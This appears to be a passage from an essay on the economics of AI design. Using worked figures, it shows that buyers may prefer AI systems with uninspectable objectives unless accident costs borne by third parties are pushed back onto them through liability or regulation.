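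Suppose a design with a fully readable objective loses a further 3 percent of the value of a task worth 200, or 6. An objective with a hidden flaw causes an accident 2 percent of the time, each accident costs the buyer 500, and inspection would prevent half of them. Inspection then saves 5 on average, which is less than 6, so the buyer chooses the unreadable design. If accidents happen 3 percent of the time, inspection saves 7.5 and the buyer chooses the readable one. AMI Labs' choice of markets makes sense by this calculation, since mistakes in hospitals and process control are expensive.

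The calculation changes if someone else bears part of the cost. If 400 of the 500 is for a pedestrian's injuries that the warehouse never pays for, inspection saves the owner only 1 at the lower accident rate and 1.5 at the higher one. The owner then picks the unreadable design at both rates, even though the readable one would be better for everyone taken together at the higher rate. Competition can therefore preserve a goal input that is convenient for buyers but doesn't protect other people, unless liability or regulation makes buyers pay for the harm.
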